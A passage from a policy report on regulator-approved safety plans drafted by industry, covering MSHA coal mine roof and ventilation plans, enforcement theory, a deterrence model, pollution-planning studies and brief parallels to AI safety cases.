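# Industry-Drafted Safety Plans and the Regulator's Power to Revoke Approval

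## What it means to delegate the drafting of a safety plan

The operator of an underground coal mine in the United States writes its own plan for preventing roof falls. Under the federal rule *30 CFR § 75.220*, a district manager of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the mine safety regulator, approves the plan or refuses it in writing. Once the plan is approved, departing from it is an offence.

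In this report, plan delegation means an arrangement in which the regulated party, or a group of the people affected, drafts a plan, and a regulator approves it, enforces it and can revoke its approval. The drafter may be a company, a landowner, a bank, an AI developer or a team of stakeholders. A plan is a document that sets out what the drafter will do to limit a particular harm. Approval is the regulator's formal acceptance of the plan, without which the activity is unlawful or loses a legal protection. Revocation withdraws an approval already given. Unlike an initial refusal, it can come after the drafter has relied on the approval, for example by digging a mine and hiring miners. The default is whatever applies when no approved plan exists, which may be a ban, a stricter general rule or a plan that the regulator writes.

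### Four powers that can sit in different hands

Drafting, approving, checking compliance and revoking are separate powers, and a legislature can give them to different people. With a roof plan, the operator drafts and MSHA holds the other three powers. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner must certify, but the firm has no duty to carry it out. American meat and poultry plants write food safety plans that nobody approves beforehand; government inspectors judge them later. Canada requires fish processors to get the same kind of plan approved in advance, while the United States does not. These examples come from Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), a study of laws that oblige firms to plan. Some agencies also let private auditors check compliance, which Coglianese and Lazer consider obviously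 flawed because an auditor whom the client chooses and pays has reason to go easy.

A regulator can revoke approval of a safety plan only if the plan was approved. Inspectors can cite an American meat plant for a bad plan, for example, but they have no approval to revoke. Many planning laws do not require approval, largely because of the resources it takes. Coglianese and Lazer see the most value in early approval where the criteria for a good plan are vague, where firms might treat planning as a paper exercise, or where officials know enough to give the firm useful advice. They weigh these benefits against the demand on an agency's resources, which grows with the number of sites.

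Reading a plan also takes a particular skill. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors permanently in every meat plant it oversaw, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their territory.

### Between self-regulation and rules written by the state

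In pure self-regulation, a company or its trade association writes rules that no official can enforce. At the other extreme, often called command-and-control, the state writes the rules. One name for the approaches in between is "meta-regulation". Coglianese and Mendelson, in *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, present it and self-regulation as two alternatives to command-and-control. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, defines it as a deliberate effort to induce firms to create their own internal regulations. Plan delegation is a strict form of meta-regulation in which the drafter must write a plan, an official must accept it, and the official can later withdraw that acceptance.

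Coglianese and Lazer identify three stages at which a regulator can intervene: when a firm plans, when it acts, and when the results appear. Technology-based regulation applies when the firm acts, and requires it to install a given device or follow a given procedure. Performance-based regulation sets a required result, such as a ceiling on workers' exposure to a chemical, and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. The firm must identify its hazards, decide how to control them and put both in writing, usually with a duty to keep records afterwards.

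The choice among them depends on whether the government can measure results cheaply and whether firms are similar and their technology changes slowly. If results are cheap to measure, a performance rule will usually do well, because each firm finds its own cheapest way to comply. If firms are similar and their technology changes slowly, officials can work out a good method once and prescribe it to everybody. The choice is harder when neither condition holds, as with meat. Inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which does not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but some meat has to ship before the results come back. The plants make everything from raw ground beef to meat-topped pizza, so no single technique suits them all. Each firm knows where its own production line is likely to go wrong, and a management-based rule makes it use that knowledge.

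However, as the two authors acknowledge, the conditions that stop officials from writing a good rule also make it hard for them to tell good management from bad. A firm that discovers a hazard no inspector would spot has a strong incentive to leave it out of the plan if the remedy is expensive.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model of the firm's incentives, C is the cost of planning and M is the gain or loss to the firm from carrying out the plan, which it learns only by planning. Left alone, a firm plans when the expected value E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. Suppose planning has a one-in-ten chance of uncovering a saving of $1 million and otherwise turns up nothing worth doing. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose a regulator can force the firm to act on what it finds, and there is a further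 one-in-ten chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps the public but costs the firm $2 million. E(M) drops to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not plan. A regulator that requires firms to carry out plans must therefore also require them to make plans, and it needs officials who can tell whether a firm looked properly. Coglianese and Lazer think most firms will need pushing both to plan and to carry out what they planned.

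Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that general-purpose models have too many uses and change too quickly for fixed design standards or one uniform test. They make an exception for narrow tools such as AI-assisted brakes, which can be tested like any other brakes. Their argument supports requiring AI firms to plan, but it does not extend to plan delegation, because firms can have a duty to plan without an official having to approve the result.

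### Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation

By then, the Australian criminologist Braithwaite (1982) had proposed a tougher scheme in *Enforced Self-Regulation* as a remedy for the criminal law's failure to control corporations. He thought companies were often more capable than the government of policing their own business, but not necessarily more willing.

1. The government compels each company to write a set of rules fitted to its own circumstances.
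2. A regulatory agency ratifies the rules or sends them back as too weak. Citizens' groups can comment, and the agency may not accept anything below the minimum standards that the legislature has set.
3. The company sets up, and pays for, an independent internal compliance group, which monitors the rules and recommends discipline for those who break them. Government inspectors spend most of their time auditing this group, with an occasional spot check of the business itself.
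4. If management fails to remedy a violation, or ignores a recommendation on discipline, the director of the compliance group must report this to the agency. A director who keeps quiet commits a crime.
5. Breach of the ratified rules is an offence, even though the company wrote them.

Braithwaite found working examples of each half of this, but none of the whole. Aviation and mining authorities enforced rules that companies had written, and drug-testing laboratories had to run internal inspection units under government supervision. According to a chapter in *Regulatory Theory*, the article is important because it combines a real role for business in making regulation succeed with a central role for the state in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement.

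He argues that a company's own inspectors can see more than the government's. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. He also argues that rules for a single firm can be short and exact. Most countries required companies to present "true and fair" accounts or something equally vague, and a company on trial could always find an eminent accountant to call its practices acceptable. That defense would not work for a company that had broken accounting rules it wrote itself. An agency could tighten one firm's rules without arguing for years with every other industry or worrying about precedent. Managers would find it harder to dismiss a rule as stupid if they had written it, and business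 would bear most of the cost of the policing.

Much of the evidence comes from interviews with more than 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies, with most of the telling detail coming from the drug industry. It shows fairly well that a large company can police itself when it wants to. It is less clear whether compliance staff would stay as effective once the law required their director to inform on management. American drug regulators had already faced this problem. They agreed not to routinely ask for laboratories' internal quality reports, because the industry argued that staff would stop being frank if they expected officials to read them. Braithwaite's compromise was to let the company keep such reports secret as long as it followed the compliance group's advice.

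He conceded that the approach had several drawbacks. Agencies would have to read thousands of sets of rules, although he guessed that copying and standard forms would limit the work. Mine officials told him that about ninety percent of dust-control plans were questionnaires that the agency supplied and the company filled in, which raises doubts about how much of the drafting companies did. Cosy local deals would become easier because national campaigners seldom get involved in one factory's permit, so he wanted certain limits, such as the level of dust in coal mines, set nationally and closed to negotiation. Small firms cannot support an independent compliance group, so the government would have to keep inspecting them directly.

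Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about the independence of the compliance group. He wanted compliance staff to answer to their own superiors, not to plant managers, and to have direct access to the chief executive or a board committee, but he accepted that no safeguard would be complete. Executives who cannot dismiss compliance staff can still give them poor offices and refuse their travel. He wrote that there was "no satisfactory answer" to the charge that companies would draft their rules to evade the law, except that business finds ways around every system of control. He suspected that simple rules written by companies would be no easier to evade than complicated ones written by the state, but said that only evidence could settle the question.

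Revocation hardly figures in Braithwaite's scheme. The agency vets the rules, audits the compliance group, makes spot inspections and prosecutes, so the threat to a company is conviction. Braithwaite does mention in passing that protests by local miners had forced MSHA to reverse its approval of some roof plans. Unlike a fine, which punishes a company for breaking a plan that stays in force, revocation removes the plan and any permission that depended on it. A regulator may need to revoke approval even when the company has broken no rules, because the plan has proved inadequate.

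### Plans and safety cases

A plan states what the drafter will do but need not explain why that is enough. For example, a mine's roof plan might specify the length and spacing of the bolts that hold up the rock. An operator who installs every bolt as specified has complied with the plan even if the roof falls.

In a safety case, the drafter has to supply the reasoning for why a system is safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define one as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. They illustrate the four parts of this definition with a sketch for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the system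 is not capable enough to do such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes test results, expert consultation and reports from outsiders who have attacked the system to find its weaknesses. The scope sets out who can use the system, with what safeguards, and how much later improvement the case allows for before the developer must write a new one. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case built on this sketch would be good enough, but they do insist that the burden of proof lies with the argument for safety, so the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until that argument shows otherwise.

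AI developers also write safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and limiting severe risks across all of a company's frontier models. A safety case covers only one system. According to Buhl and colleagues, showing that the system complies with the company's framework is not enough to complete the case, because the developer must also justify the framework. If the framework permits the release of any model below a certain threshold of dangerous capability, the developer has to explain in the safety case why such models are safe to release.

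The idea comes from older safety-critical industries, and some specialists there think AI researchers have borrowed it badly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that engineers develop a safety case from the start of design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. They object that in much of the work on AI, researchers begin at release and argue that the system is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing is one step among many. They also warn of "paper safety", the profession's term for safety cases that rubber-stamp a conclusion already reached.

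An official who approves a safety case therefore accepts factual claims as well as promises. Later evidence can show that a claim is false even if the company that drafted the safety case has kept every promise, and the official must then decide whether to withdraw the approval.

When a regulator delegates the drafting of a safety plan, the first draft usually goes to someone with a good deal to lose from strict rules. The arrangement relies on the regulator being able to revoke approval years later, when the mine is open or the product is on sale. It is therefore important to know whether regulators do revoke approvals, and whether drafters write and maintain better plans because they expect this. Experience with coal mines, endangered species, fisheries, offshore oil and gas, and banks offers some evidence, and the new AI laws raise the same questions.

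## When a threat to revoke approval is believable

A company that writes its own safety plan can save money by making the plan weak. It might specify fewer roof bolts than the rock needs, or leave out a hazard that would be expensive to fix. Whether this pays depends on how likely the regulator is to notice, how likely it is to act, and how much the company then loses.

### A small model of the drafter's choice

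Let s be the amount that a weak plan saves the drafter. The regulator detects the weakness with probability q. Once it has detected the weakness it acts with probability r, and the drafter then loses L. The drafter's expected loss is q × r × L, so a weak plan does not pay when

q × r × L > s

The table compares revocation with an intermediate sanction, a penalty between a warning and revocation such as a fine, a limit on growth or a partial closure. The numbers are invented for illustration. In both rows, a weak plan saves 20 and the regulator detects half of all weak plans.

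| Sanction | Loss to the drafter (L) | Chance that the regulator acts (r) | Expected loss (0.5 × r × L) | Does a weak plan pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | 200 | 0.1 | 10 | Yes |
| Intermediate sanction | 60 | 0.8 | 24 | No |

Revocation would cost this drafter ten times what it saves by writing a weak plan, but the regulator revokes approval too rarely for the threat to work. The regulator would have to revoke approval for more than one in five of the weak plans it detects to deter the drafter. The smaller penalty does deter the drafter, because the drafter can expect the regulator to impose it.

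The regulator's ability to detect weak plans matters as much as its willingness to act. If it noticed only a quarter of them, the expected loss from the intermediate sanction would fall to 12, and submitting a weak plan would again be profitable.

The model leaves out several things. A weak plan may lead to an accident that ruins the company whatever the regulator does, so the drafter has its own reason to write a good one. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so a large fine may do little to deter a small firm. And a drafter that does not know its plan is weak does not weigh the penalties for it. Advice may do more for such firms than penalties. McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin (2019), in *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*, reviewed about 100 sources for the British government and found that schemes offering advice and expertise help improve compliance, particularly among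 small and medium-sized firms.

### Why the regulator may not act

So far r has been a fixed number, but the regulator chooses whether to revoke approval. Revocation hurts not only the drafter but also miners, who lose their wages, and customers, who lose a supplier. A regulator that cares about the public will revoke approval only if stopping the activity prevents more harm than it causes.

Suppose a weak plan carries a one-in-fifty chance of an accident that would do 1,000 worth of damage. Revoking approval then avoids an expected harm of 20. If the company is one of many small suppliers, stopping it might cost the public 5, and the regulator revokes. If it is the only supplier in the region, stopping it might cost 100, and the regulator looks for another remedy. A sole supplier can make the same calculation, so it will not take the threat seriously.

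Therefore, r falls as the drafter becomes more important. A bigger company usually has more to lose, but the larger loss may not offset the lower r. If the drafter in the table doubled in size, L might rise to 400. If r also fell from 0.1 to 0.04, the expected loss from revocation would drop from 10 to 8, and a weak plan would probably save the larger company more than 20.

The threat also becomes less believable over time. When a company first submits its plan, nobody depends on the activity yet, so the regulator can refuse with little harm to the public. Five years later, workers and customers do. A regulator may sincerely intend at the start to revoke approval of any plan that turns out badly, and still be unwilling to do it when the time comes. A company that foresees this has a reason to grow quickly.

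An expiry date makes the threat to withdraw approval a little more believable, because the regulator can end the approval by doing nothing and the drafter must provide fresh evidence to renew it. Doctors in Britain, for example, have had to revalidate every five years since 2012 to keep their licence to practise, as McEntaggart and colleagues describe. However, stopping the activity is as disruptive on the expiry date as on any other day.

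Intermediate sanctions largely avoid the difficulty. A fine moves money from the company to the state and leaves the mine open. Bank supervisors sometimes limit a bank's growth, which lets existing customers keep their service. Because these measures harm the public less than revocation does, a regulator will use them more readily.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a similar point in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the book that developed and popularised the enforcement pyramid. Braithwaite had already set out the idea in *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), a study of coal mine safety. At the base of the pyramid, the regulator tries to persuade companies to comply, and it does most of its work there. If persuasion fails, it sends a warning, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones. Near the top it suspends the company's licence, and at the tip it revokes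 the licence. The regulator moves up the pyramid when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when the company reforms.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought that an agency was in a weak position if its only real power was to withdraw licences. In their example, taking a television station off the air is so drastic that an agency can do it only after the most extraordinary misconduct, and the stations know this.

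Milder sanctions can also make the threat of revocation more believable. Suppose the regulator has already fined the drafter in the table and told it to strengthen its plan, which would mean giving up the saving of 20. If the drafter refuses, the regulator now revokes approval with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. Because the regulator already knows about the weakness, the chance of detection no longer reduces the drafter's expected loss from refusing, which is 100. The drafter therefore strengthens the plan, and the regulator doesn't have to revoke approval.

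There are two reasons to expect r to rise in this way. A company that ignores a fine may leave the weakness in place for years, so revocation would prevent more harm. A court is also likely to be more sympathetic to a regulator that has tried everything else. But stopping the activity would still do as much harm as before, so a company that is the region's only supplier may still feel safe from revocation.

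The pyramid suits some hazards better than others. Climbing it takes time, and the regulator learns about a company by seeing how it responds at each step. If a plan's first failure could kill hundreds of people, the regulator cannot start with persuasion and work upwards. It needs the power to suspend the activity at once and must be willing to use that power.

### Defaults that draw out good plans

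The company's loss from revocation, L, depends on the default, meaning what applies to the company without an approved plan. Suppose that operating under an approved plan is worth 200 to the company. If the default is a ban, L is 200. If the default is a general rule under which the company could still earn 190, L is only 10. In that case, if the regulator's chance of finding a weak plan, q, is 0.5, the expected loss from submitting one is at most 5, even if the regulator revokes approval every time it finds one.

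The default also affects what the company puts in its first draft. Lawyers use the term "penalty default" for a rule made deliberately unwelcome so that people will reveal what they know to escape it. A company that faces a crude and expensive general rule has good reason to tell the regulator how it could achieve the same safety more cheaply. But the company needs only a plan good enough to win approval. If the reviewer approves nearly everything, a harsh default will lead companies to submit many plans that do little to improve safety.

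A ban hurts the drafter most, but it often hurts the public most too, so the regulator is reluctant to let it take effect. A default that lets the activity continue at a lower profit may be better, such as a strict general rule or a plan written by the regulator. Suppose this default would leave the company with 120 instead of 200. L is then 80, much less than under a ban. But if the regulator is willing to impose the default in six cases out of ten, the expected loss is 24, which is enough to deter.

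Ayres and Braithwaite had something like this in mind when they drew a second pyramid, of regulatory strategies, in which an industry that abuses its freedom to write the rules can expect to lose it. Self-regulation is at the base, followed by enforced self-regulation, Braithwaite's 1982 scheme for companies to write their own rules, and then by rules written by the state.

McEntaggart and colleagues report some evidence that the threat of state regulation, which scholars call the "shadow of authority", can motivate firms to regulate themselves and improve their existing schemes. They add that monitoring without explicit threats may improve results more. They also found that industries with a strong say in their own standards tend to set them low, as studies of food and alcohol marketing in several countries showed. Many of the sources they reviewed relied on firms' own accounts of their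 motives, and only one used an experiment. The schemes were also often voluntary, so the findings apply only loosely to legally binding plans.

### Six conditions

The model suggests six conditions under which drafters will believe a threat to revoke approval and write better plans because of it.

1. A default that bites. Losing approval must leave the drafter much worse off than keeping it. Otherwise L is too small to matter, however determined the regulator is.

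2. A reviewer able to judge the plan. Somebody at the regulator must be able to tell a weak plan from a good one, both before approval and afterwards. Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020), in *Regulating Agencies*, conclude that a duty to plan works best when the regulator can evaluate the plans. They add that this is harder when the firms are all different.

3. Terms enforceable as law. The plan must bind the drafter, and its terms must be definite enough for an inspector to prove a breach. A stated distance between roof bolts meets this test, whereas a promise to manage roof hazards responsibly does not.

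4. Evidence after approval that does not come only from the drafter. This could come from inspections, independent measurements or workers who report problems. A drafter that supplies all the evidence can keep q low by leaving things out. In a study of state pollution programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, the author notes that closer monitoring could make reported releases go up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

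5. Intermediate sanctions. The regulator needs penalties that it can afford to use often. They deter in their own right, and they give the regulator a way of reaching revocation by steps.

6. Grounds for revocation that survive a court. The r in the model is the chance that the drafter actually loses its approval, so it includes the chance that the decision stands on appeal. If courts overturned half of all revocations, an r of 0.1 would become 0.05. The law should allow the regulator to revoke approval when new evidence shows that a plan is inadequate, and not only when the drafter has broken it. Assurances, which are promises by the regulator not to demand more from the drafter after approval, can narrow these grounds.

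Because the model multiplies q, r and L, a high value of one cannot make up for a near-zero value of another. A company has no reason to fear a ban if nobody will ever detect that its plan is weak, and an expert reviewer achieves little if the courts reinstate every revoked approval.

Some of the conditions can partly replace each other. For example, strong intermediate sanctions reduce the need for revocation, but they do not remove it, because a company may keep paying fines if they cost less than a better plan.

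### Evidence from several industries

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether a duty to plan changes what companies do. In the 1990s, fourteen American states adopted laws that required manufacturers to review production processes and develop goals and procedures for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. The states did not dictate the goals or the methods. Bennear compared changes at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not, using panel data (repeated observations of the same plants) for just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States.

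Plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means creating less toxic waste instead of treating it afterwards. The sample is large and the differences between states provide a reasonable comparison, so the results are good evidence that compulsory planning can help even when the state lets the company decide what goes in the plan. But they do not show how much an official's approval, or the power to revoke it, would add.

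The release figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register that relies on the plants' own reports, so a plant can look cleaner by releasing less or by reporting less. Bennear examined both the quantities reported and whether plants under the planning laws reported fewer chemicals. The greater use of source reduction suggests that at least part of the improvement was real, although plants report that themselves too.

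Later work supports the general idea but does not repeat her test exactly. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* covers both the state programmes and the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. It uses differences in the timing and features of the state programmes, and reports strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* (2015) examines how well some 370,000 source-reduction projects from 1991 to 2012 worked, but companies may have had many reasons for starting them besides a legal duty to plan.

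A well-written plan may make no difference in practice. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies that promise to police themselves actually do so, using a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

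An earlier paper by the same two researchers also supports this. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), they studied a self-policing programme run by the Environmental Protection Agency, the federal pollution regulator. On average, facilities that joined had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, and regulators then scrutinised these facilities less. The researchers found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records and none among those with worse records.

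A regulator can sensibly spend less time on companies that have behaved well. But if companies keep their promises because they are closely watched, rewarding a promise with fewer inspections may weaken their reason to keep it. In the model, this is a fall in q after approval. The companies that most need to improve also seem the least likely to do so just because they have promised to.

The result on explicit threats seems to conflict with the model, in which a threat may fail to deter but cannot do harm. Short and Toffel argue that enforcement can strengthen or undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. Another possible explanation is that regulators tend to threaten facilities they already distrust, which would have done worse anyway. In either case, these facilities had chosen to regulate themselves, whereas a mine operator cannot lawfully dig without an approved plan. The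 finding is a reason for regulators to watch closely and threaten sparingly, in line with the enforcement pyramid, but not to give up the power to punish. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence.

Toxic releases are common enough for researchers to count, but many safety plans exist to prevent rare disasters, for which there is much less evidence. The fullest discussion is in the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, set up a committee to write the report at the request of the federal pipeline regulator. The committee drew on academic research and on case studies of pipelines in the United States and Canada and of offshore oil and gas in the United States, Norway and Britain.

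The committee classified rules by whether they target a single cause of accidents or the overall risk, and by whether they specify means or ends. It rejected the label "performance-based", which officials often apply to a duty to run a safety management system, because a company can comply with that duty without showing that it has fewer major accidents. Such rules rest on the presumption that steady attention to risk reduces the likelihood of disasters, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically".

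American offshore drilling shows the difficulty. Many observers presumed that the rules were working well until April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. The rules consisted largely of narrow technical commands, which became less suitable as the industry's operations grew more varied and complex. The committee points out that this weakness was apparent in principle before the disaster but had not yet shown up in the accident figures. A regulator that waits for accidents to reveal a weak plan may therefore wait too long. The committee suggested that regulators and industry collect data on near misses, but warned that these may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to serve as enforceable targets.

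The committee advised regulators to consider whether they can enforce and motivate compliance, for example through audits and field inspections, and whether companies are capable of doing what the rules ask, before relying on management systems. The first consideration fits the model well, and the second is a useful addition because threats cannot make a company write a good plan if it does not know how.

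This is the judgment of experienced people, not a measurement of how well the rules work. The Transportation Research Board committee complained that claims about the merits of different kinds of regulation are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking. The field is also small. Coglianese, whose work with Lazer set out the case for management-based regulation, sat on the committee. Bennear briefed it and reviewed its draft, and Short advised on and reviewed the British study by McEntaggart and colleagues. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. Carrigan and colleagues add little independent support, since they drew their conclusions about regulation from the most cited articles on each type of rule.

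The effects of planning and enforcement are the hardest to separate. A state that passes a planning law may also hire more inspectors or offer companies technical help, and comparisons between states will tend to attribute the effects of all three to the law. Comparing different state programmes helps somewhat, but states choose the features of their programmes, and the most committed states may choose the strictest ones. Short and Toffel study surveillance directly, but regulators chose which facilities to watch, and facilities chose whether to make a promise. A better test would take similar companies with the same duty to plan and vary the chance of inspection or punishment, preferably at random.

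Revocation is even harder to study this way. None of these comparisons is between companies that could lose an approval and companies that could not, so they give no estimate of r for revocation. The best available guide is how often regulators have revoked approvals and what happened when they did.

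## Coal mine roof and ventilation plans in the United States

American coal operators have drafted their own roof and ventilation plans under federal law since the Coal Act of 1969, and courts have reviewed both refusals to approve plans and a revocation of approval. In two of these cases, both from the same MSHA district, the operator wanted its machines to cut 40 feet into the coal. MSHA won Prairie State, which concerned a refusal, but lost Knight Hawk, which concerned a revocation.

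### From draft to binding plan

In the Mine Act of 1977, Congress divided responsibility for mine safety between two agencies. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor, writes safety standards, inspects mines and issues citations. Operators take their challenges to the independent Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, whose five members the President appoints for six-year terms with the Senate's consent. Most federal agencies both make policy and judge disputes about it, but Congress wanted the judges of mine safety disputes to be free of the policymakers' influence.

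Congress thought roof control and ventilation were too complex and too dependent on local conditions to be governed only by the general standards that apply to every mine. Judge Pillard (2015) describes how an operator gets a plan for a particular mine in *Prairie State Generating Company LLC v. Secretary of Labor*.

1. The operator drafts a roof plan and a ventilation plan that it considers suitable for the mine's geology and its method of mining.
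2. Before submitting them, it gives copies to the miners' representative, who can send comments to MSHA.
3. The manager of the local MSHA district, one of twelve in the country at the time, judges the plans with the help of specialists in roofs and ventilation.
4. A manager who finds a plan inadequate refuses it, explains why, and gives the operator a chance to fix it. The two sides then have to negotiate in good faith.
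5. Once the manager approves a plan, its terms bind the operator as if they were regulations. An operator that mines without an approved plan risks citations, orders to withdraw from the mine, civil fines and criminal penalties.

The manager has a stronger negotiating position than the operator. The manager acts for the Secretary of Labor, who is ultimately responsible for a plan's contents, and the operator cannot lawfully mine until the manager agrees to the plan. Mining is therefore banned by default, which easily meets the first of the six conditions for a believable threat.

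Even after approval, MSHA must review each ventilation plan every six months to check that it still suits the mine, and operators often propose changes themselves. MSHA estimates in a proposed rule, *Ventilation Plan Approval Criteria* (2025), that about 215 underground coal mines submit 14 new and 760 revised ventilation plans a year, or between three and four per mine. An operator that resists a manager over one part of its plan will probably need the same manager's agreement to something else within months. This gives managers considerable everyday influence even when they don't revoke approval.

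The Mine Act does not say how an operator can appeal a manager's refusal to approve a plan, so MSHA and the operators developed a workaround called the technical citation. The operator briefly mines on its own terms without approval, and MSHA cites it and asks for a token penalty. The operator contests the citation before one of the Commission's administrative law judges, and can then appeal to the Commission itself and finally to a federal appeals court. In 2006 Congress wrote this procedure into the law for accident response plans, but for roof and ventilation plans it is still based on practice and MSHA's policy manual.

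The technical citation lets an operator challenge the manager's judgment with little risk. Otherwise, the operator would have to accept the manager's terms or mine illegally and could face serious penalties. But the process is slow, and the operator has to mine on terms MSHA will accept until the case ends.

### Prairie State: a refusal that survived

In 2008 the Prairie State Generating Company proposed to open a mine at Lively Grove in southern Illinois. It planned to use large remote-controlled machines that tunnel into the coal, pass it back for removal, and then withdraw so that miners can bolt the newly exposed roof. Deeper cuts let a machine dig more coal before it has to withdraw, but leave a longer stretch of roof unsupported until miners bolt it.

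MSHA knew that mines in the area were at risk of roof falls and methane. The district manager wanted narrower openings, shorter cuts and about twice as much air.

| Term of the plan | Prairie State's proposal | What the manager would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of each cut | 40 feet | 20 feet |
| Width of tunnel entries | 20 feet | 18 feet |
| Diagonal span where tunnels cross | 68 feet | 64 feet |
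| Air per minute | 9,000 to 12,000 cubic feet | 20,000 to 25,000 cubic feet |

Prairie State thought it could manage with less air because it would use a "fishtail" system, which splits the incoming stream so that fresher air reaches more of the mine. Over about a year, the company and the manager exchanged letters and held more than thirty discussions but did not agree on any of the four points. The company then triggered two technical citations, and the judge eventually set a combined penalty of $200 for them.

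MSHA has to prove the basis of any citation it issues. Prairie State's main argument was that this burden of proof required MSHA to show that the company's plans were unsuitable, and that the Commission should decide the question afresh, without giving the manager's opinion any special weight. The Commission instead asked whether the manager had been "arbitrary and capricious". Under this test, the reviewer checks that an official looked at the relevant facts and drew a reasonable conclusion from them, but does not have to agree with the conclusion.

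Commissioner Michael Young dissented. He thought his colleagues had replaced MSHA's burden of proof with a lenient check on whether the manager's negotiating position was rational.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the Commission in June 2015. As Pillard explained, a technical citation accuses the operator only of mining without an approved plan, which Prairie State had admitted in order to get a hearing. The Commission could reasonably defer to the manager on the separate question of whether the plan should have been approved. An approved plan works like a small regulation for one mine, and courts already deferred to the Secretary's reading of general mine safety regulations. The negotiations also protect an operator much as consultation on a new rule protects the public, because the operator learns the agency's reasons and can answer them.

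Two years earlier another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, had gone further in Mach Mining. The district manager wanted extra measuring points in the mine's bleeder system, the passages that carry gas away from worked-out areas. The Commission accepted that readings from the existing points could not show whether enough air was reaching the methane to dilute it. The Seventh Circuit reasoned that a manager who approves a plan is setting a standard, not enforcing one. It held that the Mine Act requires the Commission to defer, whereas the D.C. Circuit decided only that the Act allows it to.

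This difference may matter more now than it did in 2015. The D.C. Circuit relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, because Prairie State had not disputed that the doctrine applied. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 in *Loper Bright* but left earlier decisions in force. The Prairie State decision therefore still stands, but its reasoning is easier to attack than that of Mach Mining, which did not depend on *Chevron*. An operator can appeal to either the D.C. Circuit or the appeals court for the region where its mine is, and will presumably choose the one that seems more likely to rule in its favor.

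Prairie State also accused the manager of applying blanket rules instead of judging its mine individually. An internal MSHA letter advised managers to start new mines with 20-foot cuts and to consider deeper ones only after seeing how the roof and ventilation held up. The manager testified that no operator could get 40-foot cuts without that evaluation, and that 18-foot entries were his standard practice. This partly supports the complaint. But he had also considered evidence that the seam at Lively Grove was gassy and that shorter cuts would make methane and dust easier to control, and the court accepted that he had used his judgment. He allowed the deeper cuts after the mine had operated safely with 20-foot ones.

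Starting small was sensible because neither side had any measurements from the mine before it opened. The manager could learn what he needed by letting the company begin on cautious terms.

The case also gives operators a reason to produce any good evidence for a lighter requirement during the negotiations. Prairie State tried to show the judge plans from other mines that it had never shown the manager, and the judge refused to consider them. The appeals court did not decide whether she was right, since the company had not explained why those mines were comparable, but it said that a review should normally be confined to the material the agency had at the time.

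### Knight Hawk: a revocation that failed

Knight Hawk Coal's Prairie Eagle mine in Illinois used a method called perimeter mining. In ordinary room-and-pillar mining, miners dig a grid of tunnels and leave pillars of coal between them to hold up the roof. On the way out, they remove the pillars and let the roof fall. In perimeter mining, they leave the pillars standing and take extra cuts, mostly into the solid coal around the edge of the grid. The cuts at Prairie Eagle were up to 40 feet deep. Miners do not bolt the roofs of these cuts because nobody enters them.

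Both sides agreed that perimeter mining was safer than other methods of retreat mining. Miners spend less time near moving machinery and breathe less dust. Rajkovich, Young and Althen, writing for the Commission's majority in *Secretary of Labor v. Knight Hawk Coal, LLC*, point out that leaving the pillars in place also protects the farmland above from sinking.

MSHA conditionally approved the method at Prairie Eagle in 2006 and fully approved it in 2010 and again in 2015. According to a later order of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, multiple district managers had reviewed the plan over its twelve years in force.

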